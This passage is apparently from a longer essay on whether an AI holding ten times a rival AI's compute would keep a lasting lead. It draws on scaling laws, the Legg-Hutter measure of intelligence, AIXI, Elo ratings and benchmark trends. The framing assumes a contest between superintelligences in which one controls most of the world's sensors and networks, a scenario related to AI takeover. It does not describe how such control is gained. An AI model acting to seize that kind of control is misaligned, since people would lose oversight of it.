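The incumbent could instead train and run a model with more parameters. This is the most likely way for extra compute to produce ideas that no number of smaller copies would have, if extra compute can do so at all. Biology offers suggestive evidence. The brains of our ancestors became about four times larger over five million years, and Yudkowsky infers that the benefits of extra size continued to outweigh the drawbacks. But our ancestors' brains also became better organised, and their descendants became numerous and learned to share knowledge through language, so it is hard to tell how much of human success came from brain size. Yudkowsky writes that he knows relatively little about the returns to size.

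A larger model is also slower. Erdil finds that the shortest possible time per token grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger would produce tokens about a third as fast. Google's PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters needed at least 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. When time is short, the larger model would be better only if each of its tokens were worth more than three of the smaller model's. The incumbent could use a small model to respond to attacks and a large one to plan.

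Extra compute could also let the same model think for longer about each question, if the contest allows enough time. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, doubling the length of an agent's session from six hours to twelve raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Hutter notes that many AI algorithms give better answers with more compute, but level off below the best possible answer on realistic learning problems.

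Distance also matters at very large sizes. Light takes 67 milliseconds to travel the 20,000 kilometres or so between opposite points on the Earth's surface, and a chip that performs a billion steps a second completes 67 million steps in that time. If every part of a planet-sized mind had to receive a signal from every other part before taking its next step, most of its hardware would be idle nearly all the time. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a blog post about planet-sized computers, calculates that a computer with a radius of 6,000 kilometres whose parts stayed in step would run at about 25 steps a second. That is slow for a computer but not very slow for a brain, whose neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second. If a latecomer's hardware were in a building 100 metres across, a signal could cross it in a third of a microsecond, about 200,000 times faster than a signal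 could reach the other side of the Earth.

The delay seems even longer to a fast mind. *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* estimates that people sped up a millionfold would wait what felt like three days for a reply to a message sent to the other side of the Earth. If the signals travelled along the surface at the speed of light, the wait would feel like about a day and a half.

Heat is another reason for very large computers to run slowly. The blog post on planet-sized computers considers a sphere of very small, efficient switches that cools only by radiating heat from its surface. At full speed the sphere could have a radius of up to 470 metres. If the switches ran at 3 per cent of full speed, each would give off a thousandth of the heat, and the radius could be up to 470 kilometres. The larger sphere would do about thirty million times as much computing in total, but each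 step would take more than thirty times as long.

The usual solution is to divide a large computer into compact parts that work quickly on their own and exchange results less often. A large mind organised this way is partly a collection of smaller ones, so some of the limits on copies apply to it too. But distance doesn't make the incumbent worse off than the latecomer, because the incumbent can put as much hardware as the latecomer has into one building, run the same mind there at the same speed, and still have nine-tenths of its chips left for other work.

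### From a compute ratio to a gap in ability

Whether the incumbent's extra compute gives it a lasting advantage in ability depends on how ability scales with compute. Let *C* be the latecomer's compute and 10*C* the incumbent's. Suppose both sides' compute grows at the same percentage rate, so the ratio stays at ten.

If ability grows with the logarithm of compute, the gap stays constant, at exactly 1 in base-ten logarithms.

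If ability approaches a maximum, the gap closes. A simple example is

ability = 1 − *C*<sup>−0.3</sup>

where 1 would be a perfect mind. The gap is then *C*<sup>−0.3</sup> − (10*C*)<sup>−0.3</sup>, or about half of *C*<sup>−0.3</sup>, and it halves each time both sides get ten times more compute.

Taking the best of many separate attempts produces a curve between these two. It has no maximum, but the gap slowly shrinks. The last column of the table gives the average best result of *C* attempts, in standard deviations above the mean of a bell curve.

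| Compute of latecomer and incumbent | Logarithm | Approach to a maximum | Best of many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 100 | 1 and 2 | 0.50 and 0.75 | 1.5 and 2.5 |
| 1,000 and 10,000 | 3 and 4 | 0.874 and 0.937 | 3.2 and 3.9 |
| 1 million and 10 million | 6 and 7 | 0.984 and 0.992 | 4.9 and 5.3 |

Whether the hopeful argument or the reply is right depends on how ability grows with compute. If ability grows as the logarithm of compute, the latecomer can learn every technology and gain enormous amounts of compute without getting any closer to the incumbent in ability, as long as the incumbent's compute grows equally fast. If ability approaches a maximum quickly enough, the latecomer becomes nearly as capable as the incumbent with only a tenth of the hardware.

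If there is a maximum, reaching the technology ceiling also helps the latecomer in a way unrelated to secrets. Better algorithms and chips multiply both sides' effective compute, which moves both AIs to the flat part of the curve. Forethought's rough estimates of the physical limits leave room for knowledge alone to increase effective compute by 18 orders of magnitude. At an exponent of 0.3, a gain that large would shrink the gap to about 1/250,000 of its starting size.

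A small gap in scores may still matter. In the example with a maximum, the incumbent's shortfall from a perfect score is always half the latecomer's, even when the latecomer scores 0.984 and the incumbent 0.992. If the shortfall represents mistakes, the incumbent makes half as many, so how large the gap looks depends partly on the unit of measurement.

How quickly intelligence approaches its ceiling matters as much as whether a ceiling exists. With an exponent of 0.03 instead of 0.3, the gap is 0.062 when the two AIs have 10 and 100 units of compute, and still 0.044 when they have a million and ten million. The latecomer would remain clearly behind over that whole range despite the ceiling.

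## Whether intelligence has an upper bound in theory

A score on which 1 stands for a perfect mind makes sense only if a perfect mind is possible in theory. Hutter and a fellow computer scientist, Shane Legg, defined the idea mathematically in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their measure has a maximum, but no computer can reach it, and two machines that score very close to it could still differ in ways that decide a contest.

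### A score for general intelligence

Legg and Hutter start by informally defining intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. After each action the agent takes, the environment gives it an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins after a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time.

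The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence. μ is one environment, and *E* is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer program could generate, including those that involve chance. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in μ. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward is at most 1, so *V* never exceeds 1. *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it in a loop, while a random string of the same length almost certainly has no short program. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Some such weighting is necessary because infinitely many environments can't all have equal weight.

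The weights add up to no more than 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1. As Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, the environments include a heaven that gives full reward whatever the agent does and a hell that never gives any. Every agent therefore scores above 0 and below 1.

An agent must do well in many environments to get a high score. Legg and Hutter calculate that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would score very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A program that kept a table of which action had earned the most reward after each observation would score higher. Speed does not affect the score, because the agent and the environment take turns. An agent that needs a century for each action scores the same as one that needs a second, provided they choose the same actions.

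### AIXI and its finite imitations

The agent with the highest score is called AIXI, and Hutter defined it before the measure existed. It chooses each action in four steps:

1. It considers every program that could be generating its environment and eliminates those that contradict its experience so far. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes this elimination as the way AIXI learns.
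2. It weights the remaining programs by simplicity, halving the weight for each extra bit.
3. It works out the expected reward of every possible plan, including what to do after each possible response.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan.

Even AIXI would not always win. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. A player who says yes gets the note, except at the thirteenth, where a player who says yes is shot. An intelligent player will have learned by then to say yes, and dies, while a player who misses the pattern might survive. The upper bound on intelligence is therefore a maximum of expected success, given what an agent has had the chance to learn.

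No computer can run AIXI. To find the Kolmogorov complexity of an environment, a computer would have to know which of the shorter candidate programs eventually produce an answer and which run forever, and no general method can determine this. Even with that knowledge, it could not work through all the plans in practice. AIXI would be "limit-computable" if a program could make a series of guesses that eventually settled on the right action, even if nobody could tell when it had settled. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI as usually defined is not limit-computable, partly because it is so hard to establish whether two actions are exactly tied. This corrected an earlier claim in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best can be limit-computable.

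A finite machine could still come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score if later rewards count for less and less. Leike and Hutter show this with a lookup table that lists what AIXI would do in every situation during its first *k* turns. After that, the agent can do anything, because a long enough table makes the resulting loss as small as required.

The benefit of extra hardware depends on how fast the table grows with the number of turns it covers. Suppose the environment can send only two different signals each turn. A table for *k* turns then needs about 2<sup>*k*</sup> entries, so a million entries cover 20 turns and ten million cover 23. Suppose also that each turn's reward counts for 81 per cent as much as the previous turn's. Once the table runs out, the agent can lose at most 0.81<sup>*k*</sup>, or roughly the number of entries raised to the power −0.3. This is the same curve as in the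 earlier example of ability approaching a maximum, so ten times the memory again halves the shortfall.

Nobody would build such a machine, because it wastes memory and, since AIXI is incomputable, no general procedure could fill in the table. But it shows that a ceiling can exist, that every finite machine can be below it, and that a larger machine can be closer to it than a smaller one with the same design.

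### From tic-tac-toe to the open world

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter uses games to distinguish a ceiling that players reach from one that exists only in theory. The nine squares in tic-tac-toe can be filled in at most 362,880 orders, and people easily learn a strategy that never loses. If the world consisted only of tic-tac-toe, two competing AIs would both be at the ceiling, and more compute would help neither.

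Chess has an optimal strategy too. A player could find it by following every line to the end of the game and working backwards, assuming that each side always makes its best move. Hutter considers this infeasible in our universe, though he thinks there might be just enough matter to build a perfect chess player, and probably not enough for a perfect Go player. It is easy to invent a game that even a computer made from all the matter we could ever reach couldn't play perfectly. Players of such a game could keep improving without ever reaching perfect play, so in practice they have no ceiling.

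The real world is much richer than chess, perhaps without limit. Hutter allows that intelligence could be unbounded in an open world, but the measure he developed with Legg has an upper bound. On that measure, the real world resembles chess in having a perfect player in theory, AIXI, which nobody can build.

We don't know where people stand on this scale. Hutter can't rule out that we are already close to the top, though he doubts it. He was responding to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had listed limits in "intelligence space" among the possible obstacles to an intelligence explosion. It would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had already brought us near the maximum by the time we could ask about it. A commenter on LessWrong argues that we are probably near the minimum intelligence that civilisation requires, because people built civilisations almost as soon, by evolutionary standards,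 as they were clever enough.

DragonGod, the user who started that discussion, thinks there is a lower ceiling, which people have already reached because the human brain is a universal learner. Given enough time, and enough paper to make up for a small working memory, a person could grasp anything that can be grasped. A superintelligence would be faster and have more memory, but it would have no thoughts we couldn't grasp. Others replied that nothing finite is universal, because there are always programs too big for it to run. One asked at what IQ a person becomes a universal learner, and why ten more points would then bring no advantage except speed. Even if DragonGod is right, the argument is little help to the latecomer, because it assumes unlimited time and paper, and an AI under attack has neither.

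Hutter similarly concludes that minds at the true upper bound could differ only in speed and in the information available to them. If people were not too far below the bound, they could record a society of such minds, play it back in slow motion and follow it. A latecomer at the bound could likewise understand everything the incumbent did, given time. But the incumbent would act sooner if it had converted its extra compute into speed, and it would have more information if it controlled most of the world's sensors and networks.

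### The choice of reference machine

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, or formally on the reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Changing the reference machine changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two languages. This difference is usually negligible for long strings, but it matters far more in the intelligence score, where each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. A 20-bit translator can change that weight by a factor of about a million.

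Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine on which a very short program describes a world where any departure from some fixed routine leads to zero reward forever. A version of AIXI that uses this machine gives that possibility so much weight that it follows the routine, however foolish, unless it expects the routine to earn almost nothing. It can score close to the minimum when measured with an ordinary reference machine. They also prove that any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, scores almost the maximum on some reference machine.

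*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says that AIXI has the highest possible intelligence if it and the intelligence measure use the same reference machine. It also repeats Legg and Hutter's suggestion that people might settle on the machine with the fewest internal states as the reference. Leike and Hutter regard their own constructions as unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural machine. A rule that the machine must have a short translator to some standard one still requires someone to choose the standard.

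This objection undermines any claim that a particular mind is near the maximum, but it doesn't remove the upper bound, since there is a maximum below 1 whichever reference machine one chooses. It is also less damaging to comparisons between two AIs. If they have the same designs, they presumably start from the same assumptions about which worlds are likely, and a bad choice of reference machine would handicap both.

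The scale has another weakness that matters more for a contest between superintelligences. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity below 100 bits, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A war with another superintelligence is a complex environment. If the shortest program that could simulate the rival and its surroundings were a billion bits long, the contest would have a weight of 2<sup>−1,000,000,000</sup> in the score. Two AIs could have scores that matched to millions of decimal places even if one of them won every time, and Hutter himself allows that a tiny lead on the scale might be decisive.

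### Scales with and without a top

Anyone can turn a bounded scale into an unbounded one. Hutter's example is a chess program whose intelligence *I* rises towards a maximum of 1. If we report 1/(1 − *I*) instead, its score rises towards infinity. The transformation changes programs' scores but not their ranking.

The effect on a comparison can be large. The table compares the two AIs from the earlier example on three scales. In that example, ability equals 1 − *C*<sup>−0.3</sup> and the incumbent always has ten times the latecomer's compute.

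| Compute of latecomer and incumbent | *I* | 1/(1 − *I*) | Base-ten logarithm of 1/(1 − *I*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 100 | 0.50 and 0.75 | 2 and 4 | 0.3 and 0.6 |
| 1,000 and 10,000 | 0.874 and 0.937 | 8 and 16 | 0.9 and 1.2 |
| 1 million and 10 million | 0.984 and 0.992 | 63 and 126 | 1.8 and 2.1 |

The gap shrinks on the first scale, grows on the second and stays the same on the third. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a program at 1 seems a thousand times as intelligent as one at 0.001, not infinitely more. That is a judgement about what "intelligent" means, and we can't infer from it who would win.

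Ord gives a more practical example, based on how long a system runs on average before it fails, which engineers often measure. A system that gets 99 per cent of its tasks right fails about once in 100 tasks, and one that gets 99.9 per cent right fails about once in 1,000. As accuracy approaches 100 per cent, the time between failures goes to infinity, but the system has only become perfectly reliable at tasks of that kind. Another system might still do harder tasks, or do the same ones with much less compute. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a time horizon based on how long a person would need for the tasks an AI can complete. Ord applies the same reasoning to this measure and concludes that an infinite time horizon would not mean infinite intelligence.

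Games have a scale that avoids part of the problem, because its units are chances of winning. A player's Elo rating comes from results against other rated players. If A has rating *R*<sub>A</sub> and B has rating *R*<sub>B</sub>, A's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give 0.5, a lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives about 0.91, or odds of ten to one. Only the difference matters, so a lead of 400 points means the same odds among beginners as among champions.

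Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength in the Bradley–Terry model. In this statistical model of contests, the odds that A beats B are A's strength divided by B's. Adding 400 Elo points multiplies strength by ten, so chess programs' linear improvement in Elo is exponential improvement in strength. People sometimes write that chess programs have improved only linearly, unlike AI in other fields, because they are measuring the improvement in Elo.

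Claims about diminishing returns also depend on the choice of scale. Suppose that ten times the compute always doubles a program's strength. A plot of strength against compute shows diminishing returns, because compute has to grow much faster than strength, but a plot of Elo against the logarithm of compute shows a straight line that rises 120 points for every tenfold increase. On either plot, an incumbent with ten times the latecomer's compute has odds of two to one. A better test for the contest is how the odds change when both sides grow and their compute ratio stays fixed. If the odds move towards even, the latecomer is catching up on any scale.

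### Sorting the possible limits

Ord lists six limits at which a self-improving AI might stop improving. Some are limits on technology, some are on resources, and only one is on intelligence itself.

| Limit in Ord's list | Kind of limit | What would lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Intelligence ceiling | Nothing |
| Intelligence per unit of resource | Resource limit, once the designs are optimal | More chips, energy and matter |
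| The hardware paradigm, such as silicon | Technology ceiling for one kind of chip | A different kind of computer |
| The algorithmic paradigm, such as neural networks | Technology ceiling for one kind of algorithm | A different kind of algorithm |
| Training data | Resource limit | New observations, or a copy of somebody else's data |
| Earlier stalls | Technology that stops short of its ceiling | Research by an AI without the same weakness |

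Paradigm limits would not make two AIs differ in intelligence if both had really finished all research, since both would have moved on to the best kind of computer and algorithm. But two AIs could differ if one stalled before then. Ord suggests that an AI might stop improving because of limitations in the system it started from, or because it struggled with its own growing size and complexity. Two AIs with different origins might stall at different levels, and the one that stalled lower would never reach the technology ceiling by its own efforts. The second premise of the reply would then be false, but the incumbent might be the one that had stalled.

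Training data is harder to classify. A side can copy a data set as easily as a design, so a latecomer that stole the incumbent's data would have it permanently. But data goes out of date, and the incumbent could keep collecting observations that the latecomer never saw. Ord notes that existing data contains especially little knowledge that people can't easily put into words and few details of particular situations. An AI that ran most of the world's machines would gather a great deal of both.

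At the upper limit of intelligence, more resources would no longer make a mind more intelligent. Ord stresses that such a mind would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. It would still need experiments to learn about the world, it could lose a game that was stacked against it, and it would be unable to predict some things. Below that limit, an AI with optimal designs could keep becoming more intelligent for a very long time by adding resources. If it spread through the galaxy at a steady speed, the volume it reached would grow with the cube of the time.

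### The same designs on different machines

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in a footnote to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that any particular computer has its own intelligence ceiling. A fixed stock of hardware can run only a finite number of algorithms. One of them must be at least as good as all the others, and once the hardware is running it, no software change can make the computer more intelligent.

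The number of algorithms is finite but enormous. A memory of *n* bits can be in 2<sup>*n*</sup> states. For a gigabyte, or 8 billion bits, that number has about 2.4 billion digits. The argument therefore shows that a limit exists but not how high it is, and Forethought adds that other limits might stop progress well below it. Hutter similarly wrote in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that if each individual in a virtual society has limited compute, its intelligence stays limited too, even if its algorithms improve.

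Suppose one AI has ten times as much hardware as a latecomer, all of the same kind. By leaving the extra hardware idle, it can run every program the latecomer can, so its best program is at least as good. It can also run programs that don't fit on the latecomer's hardware, and one of those may be better. A copy of such a program would be little use to the latecomer, which could not run it fast enough, or at all.

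AIXI*tl*, a version of AIXI that a computer can run, shows how one design produces different levels of ability. Hutter (2003) constructed it in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, and it is guaranteed to do better than any other agent whose program is at most *l* bits long and runs within a time limit *t*. It achieves this by brute force, with a running time of the order of *t* × 2<sup>*l*</sup>. If both AIs used this design, an incumbent with ten times the compute could run the candidate programs for ten times as long, or consider candidates about 3.3 bits longer, since 2<sup>3.3</sup> is about ten. This is a tiny gain for so much hardware, and any practical design would have to search far more efficiently.

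Hutter argues that evolutionary pressure in a society of competing AIs would push them all towards AIXI, until they fell short of it only because their compute was limited. If so, any remaining differences in intelligence would come from differences in resources.

The larger machine's best program might be vastly better than the smaller machine's, undetectably better, or no better at all. In tic-tac-toe, for example, the perfect strategy fits on the smaller machine, so both AIs would stop improving at the same level.

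## What scaling laws show about an intelligence ceiling

Scaling laws are formulas that researchers fit to measurements of AI systems with different amounts of compute. They are the best evidence on whether AI systems keep getting smarter with more compute. Measured performance keeps improving across roughly the whole range of compute that researchers have tested. But several of the formulas include a ceiling, even though people often cite scaling laws as showing none in sight. Each formula also describes performance on a particular kind of test.

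### Predicting text

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. It gives every possible token a probability, and its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0.

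Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell as a power of compute:

*L* = (*C*<sub>c</sub>/*C*)<sup>0.05</sup>

where *C* is the compute and *C*<sub>c</sub> a constant. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, and the trend held over eight orders of magnitude. Taken literally, the formula has no floor. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in the curve but knew there had to be one, because nobody can predict text perfectly. They conjectured that models of this kind would stop improving at about 10²⁴ operations, give or take an order of magnitude. AI companies have since gone far past that amount, and their models have kept improving, though partly for reasons other than better text prediction.

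Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor into the formula. They trained over 400 models and fitted

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>*a*</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>*b*</sup>

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. The second term is the loss that comes from the model being too small, and the third is the loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text. *E* is what remains however large both become. Their fitted values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28.

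Those values were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published graph and got a much better fit with *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, *a* = 0.3478 and *b* = 0.3658. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the published exponents less accurate. The correction did not change the original paper's practical advice to increase model size and training text equally, so that ten times the compute means about 3.2 times as much of each. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that advice robust.

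Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their advice, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives

*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/(7 × 10¹⁰)<sup>0.3478</sup> + 2085.43/(1.4 × 10¹²)<sup>0.3658</sup>

= 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 ≈ 1.974

A model with this loss typically gives the right token a probability of 1 in 7.2. With ten times the compute, the loss would be 1.921 and the probability 1 in 6.8. With unlimited compute and text, the loss would be 1.817 and the probability 1 in 6.2.

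The next table applies the same formula to an incumbent with ten times the latecomer's compute, measured in multiples of Chinchilla's.

| Latecomer's compute | Latecomer's loss | Incumbent's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.974 | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| 1,000 | 1.863 | 1.848 | 0.015 |
| 1 million | 1.831 | 1.826 | 0.0045 |

The gap in loss between the two sides shrinks by about a third each time both get ten times more compute. If loss measured intelligence, this would help the latecomer.

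### Why loss is not intelligence

*E* is the unpredictability of the text. If a story reports the toss of a fair coin, the best any mind can do is give heads and tails a probability of one half each, for an average loss of 0.69 on that word. A mind whose loss had fallen to *E* would be using all the information that earlier words carry about later ones. Two such minds could still differ in ways that no text had tested, so *E* is a limit of the test and can't be used to locate a limit of intelligence.

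No one knows exactly where the floor is, either. Researchers estimate it by extending the curve, and Chinchilla is 0.25 above it by one fit and 0.16 by the other. All the data come from one type of neural network, so the fitted *E* may include patterns that a different design could learn.

Small differences in loss can also accompany large differences in ability. Gopher, an earlier model, used about the same compute as Chinchilla but had four times the parameters and was trained on much less text. Their losses differ by only 0.026 under the corrected formula. Yet Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, more than seven points above Gopher.

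One reason is that the loss is an average over every token, and most tokens take little thought to predict. Suppose a web page gives a very large number and then its prime factors. Only a mind that can factor the number will predict the factors, but such pages are so rare that this skill would hardly change the average. Removing the last hundredth of the loss might require most of the hard thinking. Small differences per token also add up over a long text. A difference of 0.053, the gap in the first row of the table, means that the larger model gives a passage of 1,000 tokens about 10²³ times the probability that the smaller one does.

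### Why every benchmark flattens

Benchmarks test abilities more directly, but most report scores as percentages. FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems, Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert questions from many fields, and the Remote Labor Index measures the share of freelance projects that an AI completes to a professional standard. None of these scores can exceed 100 per cent, and an AI that makes no mistakes can still score slightly lower if the answer key contains errors.

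The way people build benchmarks adds to the effect. People have little reason to publish a test that existing models already pass, so a new benchmark starts with low scores. Models then improve quickly on the questions of medium difficulty and slowly on the few that remain. Scores therefore follow an S-shaped curve whether or not AI progress is slowing. The curve flattens at the top because the test has no harder questions, and two models that score near the top could perform very differently on a harder test.

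### Practising on problems

After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program rewards the correct attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make similar attempts more likely. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) measured how this training scales with compute. Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour).

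Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 problems, regularly had the model attempt each one 16 times, and recorded the share of correct answers, *R*. The results fitted

*R* = *R*<sub>0</sub> + (*A* − *R*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (*C*<sub>mid</sub>/*C*)<sup>*B*</sup>)

Here *R*<sub>0</sub> is the starting score, *A* is the maximum the curve approaches, *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve is S-shaped when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run correctly predicted the scores over the next 50,000.

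The maximum depended on the training recipe. Doing the model's final calculations with more precise numbers raised *A* from 0.52 to 0.61, and three repeated runs suggested an error of about 0.02. Many other popular changes affected how fast the model approached its maximum but barely changed the maximum itself. The effects also depended on one another. The best recipe combined several improvements and had a maximum of 0.61, but removing any one of them usually left the maximum about the same.

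So *A* measures the score one model could reach with unlimited training on one set of problems, using one recipe and a limited number of thinking tokens. A perfect solver would score close to 1 on the same problems. Khatri and colleagues raised *A* by letting the model think for up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, and by using more problems in each parameter update. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, had a much higher *A* and overtook the smaller model using a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute.

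Two AIs that had finished all research would both know the best recipe, but a larger model and longer thinking need extra compute every time the AI runs. The incumbent's lead would therefore depend on how it used its extra chips. *B* was about 2 for the best recipe, so a model gets half of the possible gain at *C*<sub>mid</sub>, 99 per cent at ten times that compute and 99.99 per cent at a hundred times. An incumbent that only practised more would soon gain almost nothing over the latecomer. If it instead used the compute to train and run a larger model, it could have a higher maximum.

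Even the S-shape is uncertain outside the longest runs. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the flat part usually appears only late in training, after most researchers have run out of compute. Before that, a plain logarithm,

*R* = *R*<sub>0</sub> + *b* log(*C*/*C*<sub>ref</sub>)

fits about as well. In its experiments both formulas explained over 99 per cent of the variation on average. This is awkward for anyone who wants to settle the contest from such data, because the latecomer catches up on the S-curve but not on the logarithm.

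### Thinking longer about each answer

A model can also use more compute while it answers, by making several attempts or by writing out a longer chain of reasoning. Several attempts are the easier case to calculate. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

Suppose the latecomer can make 100 attempts at a task and the incumbent 1,000. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, the latecomer succeeds 99.4 per cent of the time, and the incumbent's extra attempts are nearly useless. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, the latecomer succeeds 9.5 per cent of the time and the incumbent 63 per cent. The success rate on each task has a maximum, but the incumbent's advantage reappears on harder tasks.

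The calculation applies only if a person or computer can recognise a correct answer, as a computer can when checking a formal proof. Otherwise, a thousand attempts produce many candidate answers, and the most common one may be wrong. Real attempts are also not independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If a task needs an idea the model never produces, *p* is zero and more attempts do not help.

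Performance can also level off as a single attempt gets longer, as it did for Wang and colleagues' agents. Khatri and colleagues got better results from longer thinking, but they had trained the model to use the extra tokens, and the higher token limit slowed its progress at first.

Another way to use more compute per answer is to run a larger model. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so an incumbent with ten times as many chips as a latecomer could run a model ten times as large and still produce as many tokens. But a model ten times as large should also train on ten times as much text, which takes a hundred times the training compute. Its training run would therefore take ten times as long as the latecomer's. The incumbent could accept that delay if all the research was finished and the latecomer was no immediate threat.

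### The position in late 2026

Epoch AI tries to avoid the 100 per cent limit by combining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. When a benchmark becomes too easy, harder ones can still separate the best models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, beating GPT-6 Astra's 169. The index has risen faster since late 2024, when companies began to release models that reason at length before answering, and the new record was above even that faster trend.

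Progress may have sped up less outside programming and mathematics. Epoch AI found the acceleration on three measures that lean heavily on those two fields, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily apply reinforcement learning.

These results make it hard to argue that AI has reached a ceiling. They are weaker evidence that compute alone would keep raising ability, because the index tracks progress by date, and chips, algorithms and training data all change together each year. Two AIs with identical, finished designs could differ only in compute. Only the experiments on text and reinforcement learning hold the design fixed, and they are much narrower in scope.

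METR's time horizon has the same limitation, but its units are easier to understand. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits a logistic curve (an S-curve) to each AI's chance of success on tasks of different lengths, measured by how long they take humans. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists figures up to spring 2026, gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a 50 per cent horizon of 17.4 hours but an 80 per cent horizon of only 3.1 hours, so it could sometimes do very long tasks but could reliably do only much shorter ones.

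By then METR was running out of hard tasks. The time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and attributes the uncertainty to a nearly saturated benchmark. METR added longer tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes abilities useful for AI research as increasingly difficult to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

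Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results suggest that some abilities depend on good feedback as well as on compute, though they may reflect a temporary weakness of current training, and a few tests can't show a ceiling.

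The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

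A tenfold increase in the horizon also doesn't always mean the same increase in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) studied 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

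Ord warns that an AI with an infinite time horizon, meaning perfect reliability on the benchmark's fairly narrow range of tasks, might still be bad at learning on the job, learning from a few examples, or having original ideas. Ord also doubts that today's designs would succeed at everything even with unlimited compute, because much recent progress has relied on automatic checks of the answers, and performance may level off where no such check exists. Such a ceiling would hold back both AIs in a contest equally if neither could find a better source of feedback.

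### Does intelligence grow as the logarithm of compute?

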